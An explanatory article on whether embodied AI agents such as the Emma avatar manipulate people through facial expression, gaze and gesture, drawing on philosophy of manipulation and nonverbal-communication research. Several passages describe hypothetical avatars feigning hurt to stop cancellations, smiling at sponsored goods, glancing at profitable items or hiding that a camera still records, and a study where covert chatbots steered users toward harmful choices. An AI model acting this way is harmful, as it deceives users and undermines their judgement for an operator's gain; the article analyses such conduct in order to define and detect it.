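# Manipulation by AI agents through facial expression, gaze and gesture

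## What are embodied AI agents, and how do they produce expressions?

Emma is an AI persona with a realistic human face that talks with people over live video. Nuance Labs, a start-up in Seattle, released it to the public on 9 November 2026. Emma is an embodied agent, which is an AI system that interacts through a visible body or face, whether on a screen, in virtual reality or as a robot. Besides using words, embodied agents smile, look towards the user or away, nod and gesture. People influence one another through the same nonverbal cues, sometimes honestly and sometimes not, which raises the question of whether a machine's smile could manipulate someone. Manipulation here means influencing a person by bypassing or weakening their capacity to reason, without giving them reasons.

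Emma is an AI persona made by Nuance Labs. Adults in the United Kingdom, the European Union and most of the United States and Canada can talk to it in English in a web browser, without an account, according to Skinner (2026), in *She Licensed Her Face to Nuance Labs. Then AI Emma Went Viral*. Emma smiles, blinks, moves its eyes and changes its tone of voice while the user is still speaking, according to Fox (2026), in *AI video chatbots are remarkably lifelike*. So does Nora, a second persona that the company released on 17 November. Both run on a model called Nuplex 1.0, which takes in sound and video while generating its own.

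Emma's face and voice come from Courtney Goffney, an actress and dancer who won the part at an audition and licensed her likeness. Nuance Labs explains in *Meet Emma, the First Nuplex Persona* (2026) that Goffney worked with its staff to capture how she listens, reacts and speaks. The staff then designed a character with its own habits, including a long blink for emphasis, a squint, and eyes that drift off and return. To explain why it started from one performer, the company cites research in which professional actors portrayed the same emotion in widely different ways, and other research in which AI-generated faces showed a stock version of each emotion, more intense than in posed photographs of real people.

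The underlying model needed more training material than one actress could supply. *Seattle's Nuance Labs raises $50M to give AI models human expression* (Schlosser, 2026) reports that Fangchang Ma, Edward Zhang and Karren Yang, all former Apple researchers, founded Nuance Labs in early 2025. Ma, the chief executive, believes the best training sample is two people talking naturally. *Ex-Apple researchers want to make AI voicebots feel human* (The News International, 2026) adds that the training set consists of video conversations that the company or its partners recorded. These recordings show the listener's face as well as the speaker's, so they can give the model examples of how people look when they are paying attention.

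The best-known figure about Emma comes from Nuance Labs itself. The company took 1,785 questions from its recordings of real conversations and compared when each AI system began its reply with when the person in the recording had answered. Nuplex's timing overlapped the human speaker's 89% of the time, compared with 35% for the next closest system. The comparison may have favored Nuplex, because the questions came from the company's own recordings, the kind of material it trains on, and because two of the rival products, GPT-Live and Gemini Live, ran over public connections that added network delay. The score measures only when a reply starts, so it is evidence of a humanlike rhythm, not evidence that anyone trusted Emma or did what it suggested.

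Emma spread quickly on social media. By 23 November the company was reporting more than a million conversations and 100,000 hours of talk, according to Fox, or about six minutes per conversation. Goffney, who tried it once, told Skinner that it was like looking in a mirror that did not copy her. *Critics Call Nuance Labs' AI Avatar 'Emma' Digital Blackface* (Hill, 2026) covered the objection that a technology company was presenting the image and mannerisms of a Black woman as a product. *Emma AI Is Creepy as Hell. People Keep Talking to it Anyway* (Courquet-Lesaulnier, 2026) made the same objection and described the face as both eager to please and faintly menacing. It also reported that Goffney asked for limits on Emma's talk about politics, race and religion. On 2 December, *AI Avatar 'Emma' Melts Down Into Screams and Laughter* (International Business Times UK, 2026) covered a later clip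 in which a user asked Emma to say the letter A a hundred times and got garbled noises that resembled screams and laughter.

### Three kinds of body and one loop

Emma is an avatar, an animated or photorealistic face or body that an AI system drives. Screen avatars are the easiest kind to distribute, since the user needs only a camera and a browser. Many show little more than head and shoulders, so their expressions come mainly from the face and eyes. Others have a full body and stand in public places. *Human-like Nonverbal Behavior with MetaHumans in Real-World Interaction Studies* (2025) describes one such avatar, which met visitors at the Deutsches Museum Bonn for three weeks and used a camera to keep track of who was there.

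In virtual reality, the user and the avatar share a simulated space, so distance also becomes a cue. *Examining the Use of Nonverbal Communication in Virtual Agents*, a review of 150 papers, cites the classic finding that friends talk at roughly two to five feet and that anything nearer counts as intimate. A VR character can move into that intimate range. The designer must also coordinate the character's whole body, which is hard. Expression, gesture, posture and gaze together display an emotion more accurately than any one of them alone, according to *Evaluation of Generative Models for Emotional 3D Animation Generation in VR* (2025), but how they combine remains unclear even in people.

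A social robot is a physical machine built to interact with people through speech, gaze, expression or movement. Its motors usually allow fewer expressions than a rendered face can make, but it is in the same room as the user and can turn towards people and hand them things. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) treats social robots and virtual agents as closely related because both rely on the same conversational technology.

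Embodied agents go through the same loop whatever kind of body they have. Suppose a customer talking to a sales avatar hears the price and frowns. The system picks up the lowered brows and the pause through its camera and microphone, and it may label them as doubt. It then chooses words, perhaps an offer to explain the price, and a nonverbal cue, perhaps a small nod and a softer expression. The expression policy is the part of the system that decides which cue to show at each moment. Finally, the system renders the result as moving pixels or, in a robot, as motor commands, and the customer's response becomes the next input.

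*Intelligent Agents with Emotional Intelligence* (Zall, Kheyrkhah and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in nearly the same way, into understanding the user's emotion (32% of the 298 studies surveyed), reasoning about it (25%) and expressing a response (30%). An agent that misreads a frown will respond to an emotion the user does not have, and the survey lists many causes of such errors, including subtle or ambiguous signals, cultural differences and noise.

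### From a chain of modules to a single model

Engineers have usually built this loop as a pipeline. One module detects that the user has stopped speaking, a second turns the speech into text, a language model writes an answer, another module speaks it, and a last one animates a face to match the sound. Each module waits for the one before it. If only text passes between them, the user's tone and expression are lost. While the user talks, the animation module has no agent speech to work from, so it can't make the face react.

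For *VideoFDB*, Mazumdar, Park and colleagues (2026) collected 237 clips from real two-person video calls, each centred on an event such as a laugh, a silent nod of encouragement or a pause with averted eyes. They streamed one side of each clip to AI systems. The pipelines that generated speech first and an avatar second were good at waiting for their turn, but they could not insert a cue during the user's turn. They also lagged 2.8 to 3.5 seconds behind the people in the recordings, so a nod meant for one sentence may come during a different one.

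Pipelines do have advantages. Roy, Raiman and colleagues point out in *NVIDIA PersonaPlex* that pipelines let a developer pick any voice and role, whereas early single models for speech came with one fixed voice. A pipeline is also easier to inspect because it leaves a written record of the agent's words before the face moves.

The alternative is a full-duplex model, one that takes in and produces signals at the same time, as a telephone line does and a walkie-talkie does not. Alibaba's Wan Team (2026), in *Wan-Streamer v0.1*, give the clearest public account of how one works with video. Their model divides time into units of 160 milliseconds, or four video frames. Write *u*ₖ for the user's words, sound and picture in unit *k*, and *y*ₖ for the agent's. The model learns the probability

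p(*y*ₖ | *u*₁, …, *u*ₖ, *y*₁, …, *y*ₖ₋₁),

that is, how likely each possible next piece of agent behaviour is, given everything the user has said and shown so far and everything the agent has already done. The model generates its speech and picture together from that history. It needs about 200 milliseconds to respond, and with 350 milliseconds allowed for the network the user waits a little over half a second.

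This design matters for manipulation in two ways. First, the user's face is one of the inputs to the agent's next expression, so the agent can adapt to a viewer many times within one sentence. Second, no separate component selects expressions such as smiles. The model still has an expression policy, in the sense that it shows certain cues in certain circumstances, but an investigator has to infer that policy from the agent's behaviour.

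*JAVIS* (2026) presents a model that generates speech and facial motion together and starts its reply about 200 times sooner than a strong pipeline, but it leaves listening behaviour to future work. *Integrating Facial Generation into Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Jiang, Ohashi and Higashinaka, 2026) adds a face to an existing speech model by converting three-dimensional head shapes into short codes that the model can predict alongside its speech.

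A listening face has proved harder to generate than a talking one. A speaker's mouth has to match the words closely, while many different expressions would suit someone hearing a story. *UniLS* (2025) reports that the listening face turns stiff when developers simply train both skills together. Giving a model a camera does not solve the problem either. Mazumdar and colleagues found that systems used the video when someone asked about it and largely ignored it otherwise. In May 2026 they knew of no publicly available system that conversed in full duplex with video in both directions. Six months later, anyone with a browser could use Emma.

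### Faces, eyes, heads and hands

The Facial Action Coding System, published in 1978 by the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen, is a notation for facial expressions. It breaks an expression into action units, each of which is the visible effect of one muscle, or a small group of muscles, contracting. Action unit 12 pulls up the corners of the lips, unit 6 raises the cheeks and wrinkles the skin beside the eyes, and unit 4 lowers the brows. A polite smile might involve only unit 12, while a broad smile might combine units 6 and 12. Coders also grade the strength of most units on a five-step scale from A to E.

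The code describes only movement, so a researcher can score an actress and the avatar made from her in the same units without deciding what their expressions mean. Psychologists disagree about that. Ekman argued that a basic set of emotions has nearly universal expressions. *Examining the Use of Nonverbal Communication in Virtual Agents* notes that others think a face also signals what a person intends or wants someone else to do.

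The same review covers the remaining cues. Gaze shows where a person's attention is and draws other people's attention there. It also regulates turns in conversation, because speakers tend to look away while talking and look back when they are ready to yield. Eye contact can signal liking, but too much makes people uncomfortable. A listener can nod to encourage a speaker to go on without interrupting them. Leaning forward conveys interest, while folded arms can look closed-off.

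Gestures come in five main kinds. Beats are small rhythmic movements that stress a word. Deictic gestures point at things. Iconic gestures depict what the speaker is describing, such as the shape of a box, and metaphoric gestures do the same for an abstract idea, as when someone weighs two options in their hands. Emblems, like the thumbs-up, have a fixed meaning and can replace words. Agents have used some of these for decades. Rea, a virtual agent from 1999, pointed at objects and made sweeping movements to signal that it was the user's turn to speak.

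A person or a machine can mimic any of these cues, such as an expression, a posture or a gesture, usually after a short delay.

### Why people respond socially to machines

An agent's expressions matter largely because people respond to an animated face socially, not as decoration. *Computers Are Social Actors*, a 1994 paper by Clifford Nass, Jonathan Steuer and Ellen Tauber, reported a set of experiments with ordinary desktop computers. In one, people took a lesson from a computer and then rated its performance. Those who entered their ratings on the same machine rated it more favourably than those who used another, as if to spare its feelings, although they were experienced users who knew that computers have none. Nass and his colleagues later attributed such results to habit. They argued that when a thing uses language, takes turns and fills a human role, people apply the social rules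 they already have, without believing that it is a person.

The effect may not be permanent. Evelien Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment and reported in 2023 that people no longer treated desktop computers this way, and suggested that the theory may hold only for technology that is still new. Embodied agents are newer and give far more social signals than a desktop computer displaying text. *Auditorily Embodied Conversational Agents* (2026) summarises earlier work in which users treated agents with bodies more as they would treat other people, and in which a body affected social presence, the sense of being with another social being rather than a device. Social presence can lead to trust and engagement, but not reliably. *Examining the Use of Nonverbal Communication in Virtual Agents* found that the benefits of nonverbal behaviour were inconsistent across studies. It is also not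 manipulation when someone feels at ease with an avatar or thanks it.

### Expression without feeling or effort

People only partly control their faces. Some of what a face shows comes from what the person feels, and pretending for a long time is tiring. In *The Managed Heart* (1983), the sociologist Arlie Hochschild described how flight attendants worked to keep up the warmth that their airlines sold. Expressions don't always match feelings, since people smile out of politeness and actors cry when a role requires it. But because faking an expression takes effort and sometimes fails, a human expression is still some evidence of what the person feels.

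An agent's expression is an output, so its operator, the company or person who deploys it and sets its goals, could have it look hurt whenever a customer tries to cancel a subscription. It could repeat that look thousands of times without added effort. If the system also takes the viewer's face as input, it could hold one person's gaze and glance shyly away from another, depending on what had worked on each. Such behaviour could arise without anyone scripting it if preference training, which adjusts a model towards the outputs that raters prefer, happened to reward it.

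Present systems are clumsier than that, as the letter-A clip showed. Nuance Labs has also designed Emma to keep one temperament with everyone and to disagree with users, and the company restricts what developers may do with the model. Another operator could decide differently. People who read concern in an avatar's face as they would in Goffney's will take it as a sign that someone cares what happens to them, and an operator can use that inference.

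## When does a smile, a look or a gesture count as manipulation?

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Manipulation usually falls somewhere between rational persuasion and coercion. Rational persuasion means offering someone facts, evidence or arguments that they are free to reject, while coercion means using a threat or incentive so strong that no reasonable person would resist it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Robert Noggle, 2018, revised March 2026) lists ten tactics that fall between the two, including charm, nagging, guilt trips and playing on a person's fears. Some of these barely need words, since people can charm each other or make each other feel guilty with a look.

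*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) adapted this scheme to AI systems. It uses "persuasion" for any influence on beliefs or behaviour that a person could in theory resist, which includes manipulation but not coercion. An AI system's output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it is likely to change them by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways that probably damage the person's own decision-making. Deception is manipulation that instils a false belief, but manipulation can also work without one, for example by playing on someone's emotions.

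Their definitions are for text, but their list of features that help a system persuade also includes gaze, facial expression and gesture, as sources of anthropomorphism (the tendency to attribute human traits to things that lack them). It includes mimicry too, as a source of rapport (a felt connection between two parties). None of these features is manipulative in itself, since an avatar can smile while giving a traveller accurate reasons to take the train.

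El-Sayed and colleagues also separate process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is damage to a person's ability to decide for themselves, even if the decision turns out well. Outcome harm is damage that follows from the decision. Good arguments may persuade someone to cook a child a nutritious meal that contains an ingredient the child is allergic to, which is outcome harm without manipulation. A guilt trip that gets a smoker to quit harms the process but not the outcome. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues built large experiments on this distinction in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). They hold that manipulation always harms the process, but that it harms the outcome only if it succeeds and the change is bad for the person.

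Philosophers disagree about what manipulative tactics have in common. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that manipulation is hidden influence, which the target does not notice and could not easily notice. Noggle argued in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them, for example by making someone feel guilty when they have done nothing wrong. In 2025 he widened this view to say that manipulators induce mistakes, including the mistake of giving in to pressure against one's better judgement. Klenk argues in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that the manipulator's fault is a kind of negligence, because the manipulator picks a method that works and does not care whether it helps the other person see what reasons they have.

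### Why a nod is a hard case

A nonverbal cue is never an argument, because it has no premises or logic to check. Defining manipulation as any influence that works without arguments would therefore be too broad, since it would include every friendly nod, a doctor's calm expression and the good suit an applicant wears to an interview.

Cues can still give people reasons, because they can be evidence. A dentist learns from a wince that the drill has hit a nerve. A pedestrian who sees someone point at an approaching car has a good reason to step back. Klenk allows for this, and says that a display of emotion can help people respond to reasons they really have. So it matters what a cue is evidence of and whether that evidence is good.

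An avatar has to look somewhere, but its operator is still responsible for having it look wherever sales are highest. The operator might object that even a blank stare affects people. Defenders of nudges, which are small changes in how choices are presented, argue similarly that a cafeteria manager must put some food at eye level, so it isn't manipulative to put the salad there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a crowded train. Passengers cannot avoid bumping into one another, but this does not excuse a job applicant who deliberately bumps a rival out of the door to make him late for the interview.

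### Does the cue bypass reasoning?

Taken literally, the test of whether an influence bypasses reason covers too little. Such an influence would produce behaviour without any deliberation, as people imagine, probably wrongly, that subliminal advertising does. A user who sees an avatar smile can think about the smile and discount it. People can also deliberate when they are guilt-tripped or nagged, yet both are standard examples of manipulation.

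A looser definition that counts any non-rational influence as manipulation is too broad. It would include wearing a suit to an interview and showing smokers graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body, even though the pictures may help them take seriously a danger they already knew about. If emotional appeals can be rational, the definition doesn't help, because someone still has to decide which ones are.

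The best fix is to ask whether the influence makes the person's thinking worse. El-Sayed and colleagues build this into their definition, drawing on a distinction by the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby that applies well to faces. Some influences bypass reason because the person is unaware of them, while others counter it by triggering a feeling that the person notices and that conflicts with what they have concluded. A glance that shifts a shopper's attention unnoticed would bypass reason, and a hurt look that makes someone abandon a sensible decision would counter it. A nod that helps two speakers take turns also goes unnoticed, but it doesn't make anyone's thinking worse.

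Calling a decision "worse" requires a standard. According to the encyclopedia, philosophers recognise many kinds of reasons, including moral, prudential, objective and subjective ones, and theories of this type rarely specify which kind the manipulator interferes with. For a customer or a patient, it may be enough to use the considerations that the person would regard as relevant to the choice. By that standard, a cue makes a decision worse if it leads the person to neglect those considerations or to give the cue more weight than it deserves.

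### Does it signal something false?

In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher distinguishes three kinds of robot deception. *External state deception* misrepresents the world outside the robot. An avatar might look amazed at a price, as if it were a bargain, when the shop charges the same every day. *Superficial state deception* suggests an inner state or capacity that the robot lacks, as when a machine that feels nothing looks worried. *Hidden state deception* conceals a state or capacity that the robot does have. In an example Danaher takes from earlier legal scholarship, a robot turns its eyes away from someone while a hidden camera keeps recording them.

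Brenda Leong and Evan Selinger developed that example into a wider theory of what they and others call dishonest anthropomorphism. Humanlike features automatically lead people to expect human abilities and limits. Someone who sees a robot's eyes turn away will feel unobserved, and will not consider that an infrared sensor may still detect them. Leong and Selinger therefore want social robots to signal clearly what they are doing and how they differ from people. Screen avatars are an everyday case of the problem, because their eyes play no part in seeing. When an avatar looks away, the camera may keep sending the model images of the user's face.

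Danaher considers hidden state deception the most serious kind and describes it as betrayal. He thinks superficial state deception mostly isn't deception, because of a position he calls ethical behaviourism: outward behaviour should settle, for ethical purposes, whether to treat something as having an inner state. Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They argue that emotional expressions serve to coordinate two parties, and that people react to them at once, without first forming a belief about what goes on inside, so there is no false belief to count as deception.

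This is a good objection to using false signals as the whole test. If present systems feel nothing, as the critics of social robots assume, every avatar's smile would fail the test, including smiles that mislead no one. But people also draw practical conclusions from expressions. A customer who sees concern in an avatar's face expects advice that serves their interests. If the avatar then recommends a loan that is worse for the customer and better for the lender, its behaviour as a whole does not fit concern, so the look is misleading even by a behaviourist's standard. The false-signal test works best when it covers only what people rely on: what the agent will do, what it can perceive, whose interests it serves, and what the facts are.

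A proposal from April 2026 ranks systems by how human they claim to be. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, set out four levels:

| Level | What the system claims | Example | When the authors would allow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing humanlike | A plain robot vacuum cleaner | No deception to justify |
| 1 | Humanlike features, with open reminders that it is a machine | An assistant that says it is just a robot | The standard for most uses |
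| 2 | Agency: it seems to have aims of its own and does not correct that impression | An exercise coach that says it believes in the user | With a strong reason, such as better learning or health |
| 3 | Selfhood: emotions, desires or a lasting identity | A companion that says it will miss the user | Rarely, for example to prevent a suicide |

The scheme calls for informed consent at every level, obtained in a dialogue about the system's goals, methods and risks. It has been applied to an experiment in which a small humanoid robot advised people guessing the number of jelly beans in a jar. The robot had more influence when it said that using its guess would make it happy than when it cited its computer vision. The emotional appeal was placed close to Level 3.

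For Babel and colleagues, a robot that expresses goals or emotions through movement alone already claims to be humanlike. Their remedy is mostly verbal. If a vacuum cleaner says it loves its work, they suggest that a single corrective sentence could return it to Level 1. A face is harder to correct because it still looks fond or hurt after the disclaimer ends. The levels also measure how human a system pretends to be, which is a poor guide to how it affects people's decisions. For example, a robot could remind shoppers that it is a machine and still direct their eyes to the most profitable item on the shelf.

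### Do users simply enjoy a performance?

Many people who talk to an avatar know that it is one. Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, compares such technology to stage magic and asks whether "deception" is the right word for it. He is answering critics such as Robert and Linda Sparrow, who object that robot companions work only if people believe something false about them, and Sherry Turkle, who writes that machines offer only "performances of love". Coeckelbergh also uses the word "performance", but not as a criticism. Designers set up the illusion, and users help to create it and share responsibility for it. On this view, someone who warms to a smiling avatar is no more deceived than a theatregoer who weeps at a death on stage. The encyclopedia entry likewise suggests that playing on an audience's emotions in drama may not be wrong.

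Comparing an agent's smile to an actor's performance is persuasive, but less so when somebody is paying for the smile to appear at a particular moment. Theatregoers know that the actor is not really dying and that nobody will use their tears to sell them something. They consent to the performance as they understand it. Some users do not even understand that the agent is performing. Noel and Amanda Sharkey do not object to puppet shows, but they do object when a robot draws a child into a false relationship.

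Coeckelbergh's account allows for these complaints. He wants designs open enough for users to take an active part, and he notes that some people have far more power than others to deceive or stage a performance. Bruce Tognazzini, the interface designer whose essay on magic Coeckelbergh builds on, required designers to be honest about their illusions.

### Does it serve a hidden goal?

The philosopher Radim Belohrad, quoted in the encyclopedia, holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. This would explain what is still wrong with a smile when the user knows that no one is really smiling but doesn't know that a sponsor paid for it.

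Yet manipulators often make their aims obvious, as when a teenager nags for a new phone or friends press someone to smoke. Concealing an aim is also not enough to make an act manipulative. Klenk describes a marketer who puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a new medicine. The poster does not manipulate its readers, even if the marketer does not care about each reader's goals or announce a sales target.

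An experiment with text chatbots suggests that an agent's hidden goal can lead people towards harmful choices. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss hypothetical financial or emotional dilemmas with one of three agents. One agent tried to help, one covertly tried to steer people towards a harmful option, and one had the same kind of covert goal plus a set of established psychological tactics. In the emotional dilemmas, people shifted to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with the helpful agent, 42.3% with the covert agent and 41.5% with the agent given tactics. At least three-quarters of the people who talked to either manipulative agent still called it helpful.

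So the covert objective accounted for most of the shift, and the textbook tactics added little. But the trial involved no faces, and it cannot show how much of the shift came from the concealment, because the objective was harmful as well as hidden and no group met an agent that pushed the same options openly.

Concealment matters because it affects how people weigh evidence. A shopper who knows that an avatar smiles at whatever its sponsor sells will give the smile less weight, or none. The political theorist Alan Ware and the philosopher Alan Strudler both tie manipulation to what the target does not know, and Strudler's version suggests checking whether the cue would still work if the person knew why it appeared. If it would not, its effect depended on ignorance, which is strong evidence of manipulation. A cue that passes this check may still be manipulative, since guilt and nagging can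 work on people who see exactly what is going on.

### Does it work against the user's interests?

In *Responsible Personalisation*, robotics researchers Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) define manipulation as exploiting how people think or feel to steer them in ways that mainly serve the system or its designer, at the expense of what the user would want on reflection. They say influence can be acceptable if it serves the user's own goals, is transparent and leaves room for an informed refusal. An exercise robot that gives an encouraging nod to someone who asked for encouragement would easily meet these conditions.

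Kind manipulation is the standard counterexample. Suppose Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and her friend Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. He may be right to do it, all things considered. Most people would still think it better if he found another way, which suggests that something is wrong with the method even when it helps her. A designer also can't easily judge people's interests from a distance. El-Sayed and colleagues note that advice to count calories can help one person reach a healthy weight but endanger another who is underweight.

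Interests therefore matter more for judging how bad an act of manipulation is than for judging whether it took place. They correspond to outcome harm, and a regulator or company with limited time would sensibly start with cases where that harm is large. They also explain why some non-rational influence bothers nobody. Shlomo Cohen, whose 2025 book treats manipulation as a matter of degree, counts calming another person's insecurities by non-rational means as manipulation, and calls such behaviour a "social lubricant". Most manipulation is harmless if the word is used this broadly, so a definition meant to identify a problem has to be narrower.

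### Does manipulation need an intention?

Some manipulators have a plan, as Iago does when he sets out to ruin Othello, but an AI agent may learn in training to look sad at a particular point without anyone having decided that it should. Human cases also give reason to doubt that manipulation requires a plan. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts make them feel guilty, though Joan doesn't consciously intend this. Marcia Baron argues that to manipulate someone, it is enough to want them to do something and be reckless about how one gets them to do it.

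The encyclopedia describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries many versions of an interface and keeps those that increase purchases or time spent. The algorithm could well settle on versions that people would call manipulative if a human had chosen them. Philosophers have offered several ways to judge such a case. One is to drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional. Another is to keep that requirement and deny that the algorithm manipulates anyone. A third is to say that it manipulates in a looser sense, and a fourth is to blame the designers for not taking enough care to prevent the result.

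The history of selection can explain a trained system's behavior much as intention explains a person's. If an avatar smiled at many moments during training, and the process strengthened the smiles that came before a purchase, the finished system smiles at sponsored goods because such smiles sold them, even though no one wrote a rule telling it to. Klenk proposes considering whether the influencer would have switched to another method if this one had not revealed any reasons to the person. Someone who aims to persuade would have switched, while a manipulator would have carried on as long as the method still worked. Klenk suggests that researchers could test such conditionals with causal models. With software, they can often test them directly by changing the system's reward for a cue and retraining it.

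On its own, this standard would classify too much as manipulation. Ordinary training does not reward a nod for helping people see their reasons, and may reward it simply because raters like it. Klenk accepts a similar result for humans and allows that lovers and parents often manipulate innocently. Selecting a gesture for its effect counts as manipulation only when it also damages the person's judgement, but it is still an important warning sign. Andriella and colleagues observe that manipulation operates through engagement and acceptance, so if a robot is tuned for these outcomes, manipulation will appear as success in its performance figures.

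To assign blame, Danaher asks whose goals a robot's deception serves, and the answer is usually its makers'. An operator who tells an agent to look sad intends the effect. An operator who rewards the agent for longer conversations and never checks which expressions result is reckless in Baron's sense.

### Four invented cases

An agent finishes its sentence, looks at the user and nods to show that it is the user's turn to speak. A shopping avatar smiles warmly whenever a sponsored product comes up. A companion avatar looks sad when the user starts to cancel a subscription. A sales robot, asked about two vacuum cleaners, glances at the more expensive one before answering.

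| Case | Is the user's judgement worse for it? | False signal? | Hidden goal? | Against the user's interests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nod that yields the turn | No | No, the agent is ready to listen | No | No |
| Smile for a sponsor | Yes, if it passes for a recommendation | Yes, of approval | Yes, unless the user knows of the payment | Depends on the product |
| Sad face at the exit | Yes, if guilt displaces the user's reasons | Yes, of hurt | Usually not | Yes, if the user is better off leaving |
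| Glance at the dearer option | Yes, if price alone drives it | Only if it suggests a better fit | Often | Depends on what the user needs |

An agent that nods to keep a conversation going influences the user without manipulating them, but this could change with the context. If the agent nods throughout a user's account of a reckless investment, the user may take the nods for agreement.

Whether a sponsored smile counts as manipulation depends largely on what the shopper knows. People expect a shop assistant to be friendly and to want a sale, so a smile given equally to every product is neither very informative nor very misleading. A smile given only to products from paying brands, however, looks like an honest preference. A clear "sponsored" label would weaken the effect, but a shopper might still feel drawn to the product, and only an experiment could show by how much.

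Theories that define manipulation as hidden influence have the most trouble with the sad face, because the user sees it and can guess its purpose. It puts pressure on the user by making a harmless act feel unkind, and for Noggle the resulting mistake is to stay against one's own better judgement. Context could change whether such an expression counts as manipulation. A health agent that looks worried when a patient wants to stop an essential medicine is drawing attention to a real danger, provided it also explains the danger and accepts the patient's answer. A brief look of regret after the user has already cancelled would be closer to good manners than to manipulation.

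The glance involves the least emotion and may be the hardest to detect. A shopper might follow the robot's eyes and look longer at the more expensive machine without knowing why. If the shopper has three dogs and only that machine copes with hair, the robot has pointed at something relevant. To test whether the robot is responding to the shopper's needs or to profit, an investigator could swap the machines' profit margins while keeping the products and the shopper's needs the same. If the glance shifts to the machine that now has the higher margin, the robot is responding to profit.

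### A working definition

These cases support the following definition. *An embodied agent manipulates a person nonverbally when it shows a cue that is likely to change what they believe or do by worsening their judgement, and does so because someone chose the cue, or training favoured it, for its effect on that person.* A cue worsens judgement if it misleads the person about something they rely on, distracts them from what matters to their choice, or appeals to a feeling that the situation does not warrant.

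The word "likely" means that an attempt can count even if it fails. Nonverbal deception is manipulation in which the cue instils a false belief. A hidden goal is evidence of manipulation and usually makes it worse, but the definition does not require one, because the sad face can manipulate without it. The definition does not require harm to the user's interests either, though such harm determines how serious the case is. Klenk would count more cases as manipulation. For him, a politician who wins votes with sound arguments for protecting the environment is a manipulator if the politician cares nothing for the environment. Under the definition used here, a glance towards the right vacuum cleaner is acceptable even if the motive is a commission.

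This definition makes manipulation hard to demonstrate in an experiment. If people buy more from a smiling avatar than from a blank one, the smile has influenced them. To call it manipulation, a researcher would also need to know what the buyers took the smile to mean, whether that was true, and why the avatar was smiling.

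## How much do people influence one another through face, eyes and body?

Experiments on human interaction give a baseline for what an embodied agent's cues might do. In 1993 the communication researcher Chris Segrin pooled 49 studies of how nonverbal behaviour affects compliance, with 9,977 participants in all. In many studies of this kind, a stranger asks passers-by for a small favour and the researchers vary one detail of the approach. Segrin found that people complied more often when the person asking looked at them, touched them, stood nearer or was better dressed.

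These effects were consistent but small. By a common convention, a correlation of 0.1 is small, 0.3 moderate and 0.5 large. A correlation of 0.1 would mean, for instance, that 55 people in 100 help a stranger who looks at them and 45 in 100 help one who doesn't. The verbal tactics Segrin used for comparison were no more effective, and some were less effective.

That is far from the popular claim that words make up only 7% of communication, the voice 38% and the face 55%. André, Bevacqua and colleagues (2010) explain in *Non-verbal Persuasion and Communication in an Affective Agent* that these figures come from Albert Mehrabian's experiments on how people express attitudes and feelings, and apply when someone's words conflict with their tone or expression. The figures may help explain why people disbelieve someone who sulkily says "I'm fine", but they don't apply to decisions such as choosing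 a mortgage.

Segrin's results concern what people did, usually when asked for something small. A person may hand over a coin because a steady look makes refusing awkward, without changing any belief. The studies also predate preregistration, the practice of publishing an analysis plan before collecting data, so the average may be too high if researchers mostly published their successes.

### Rapport

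Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal (1990) studied how a whole conversation comes to feel good or bad. *The Nature of Rapport and Its Nonverbal Correlates* divides rapport into mutual attention, positivity and coordination, each of which can occur without the others. Teenage boys about to argue pay close attention to each other without any warmth, and pedestrians on a busy crossing coordinate their movements while taking no interest in one another.

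What creates rapport changes as people get to know each other. Strangers expect some awkwardness, so they judge a first meeting mainly by whether the other person seems friendly and attentive. Old friends can argue fiercely and still feel in tune, but mistimed turns and awkward pauses bother them more than they bother strangers. Attention matters at every stage. This account of how rapport develops is mostly theory, because nearly all the studies Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal gathered were of first meetings.

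One meta-analysis covered eight behaviours, including smiling, nodding, gaze, leaning forward and mirroring posture. Smiling, nodding, leaning forward and facing the other person had moderate to large associations with a favourable impression, except in helping relationships, where one person was a doctor, nurse or counsellor. There the associations were mostly small. Patients may care more about a doctor's competence, or be too anxious to notice a nod, but the studies of helpers also had weaker designs, which could also explain the difference. Outside helping relationships, the average correlation across all eight behaviours was 0.33 in the 12 studies that deliberately varied the behaviour in live, fairly natural meetings, and between 0.16 and 0.18 in the other studies.

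Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal also thought that someone who feels no warmth or interest could display both and still leave the other person feeling rapport. They expected coordination to be harder to fake, because it depends on following the other person's perspective and people have less conscious control over it. A machine that adjusts its timing to the user's face many times per sentence might not have this difficulty.

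### Mimicry

The best-known experiments on coordination are about mimicry. In 1999 Tanya Chartrand and John Bargh had students take turns describing photographs with a confederate, someone working for the researchers who posed as a participant. In one experiment, 35 students each met two confederates with different habits. The students smiled about once a minute with a confederate who smiled, and about a third as often with one who didn't. They also rubbed their faces or shook their feet more with a confederate who did the same. None of the students mentioned noticing either habit.

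In another experiment, a confederate talked with each of 72 students for 15 minutes, either mirroring the student's posture and movements or sitting in a relaxed, neutral position. Students who were mimicked rated the confederate more likable (6.62 out of 9, compared with 5.91) and thought the conversation had gone more smoothly. Only one of these 37 students noticed a shared mannerism. The confederates knew whom they were copying and could have been unintentionally friendlier to those students. Judges who watched 22 of the sessions saw no such difference, but a sample that size could easily miss a small one.

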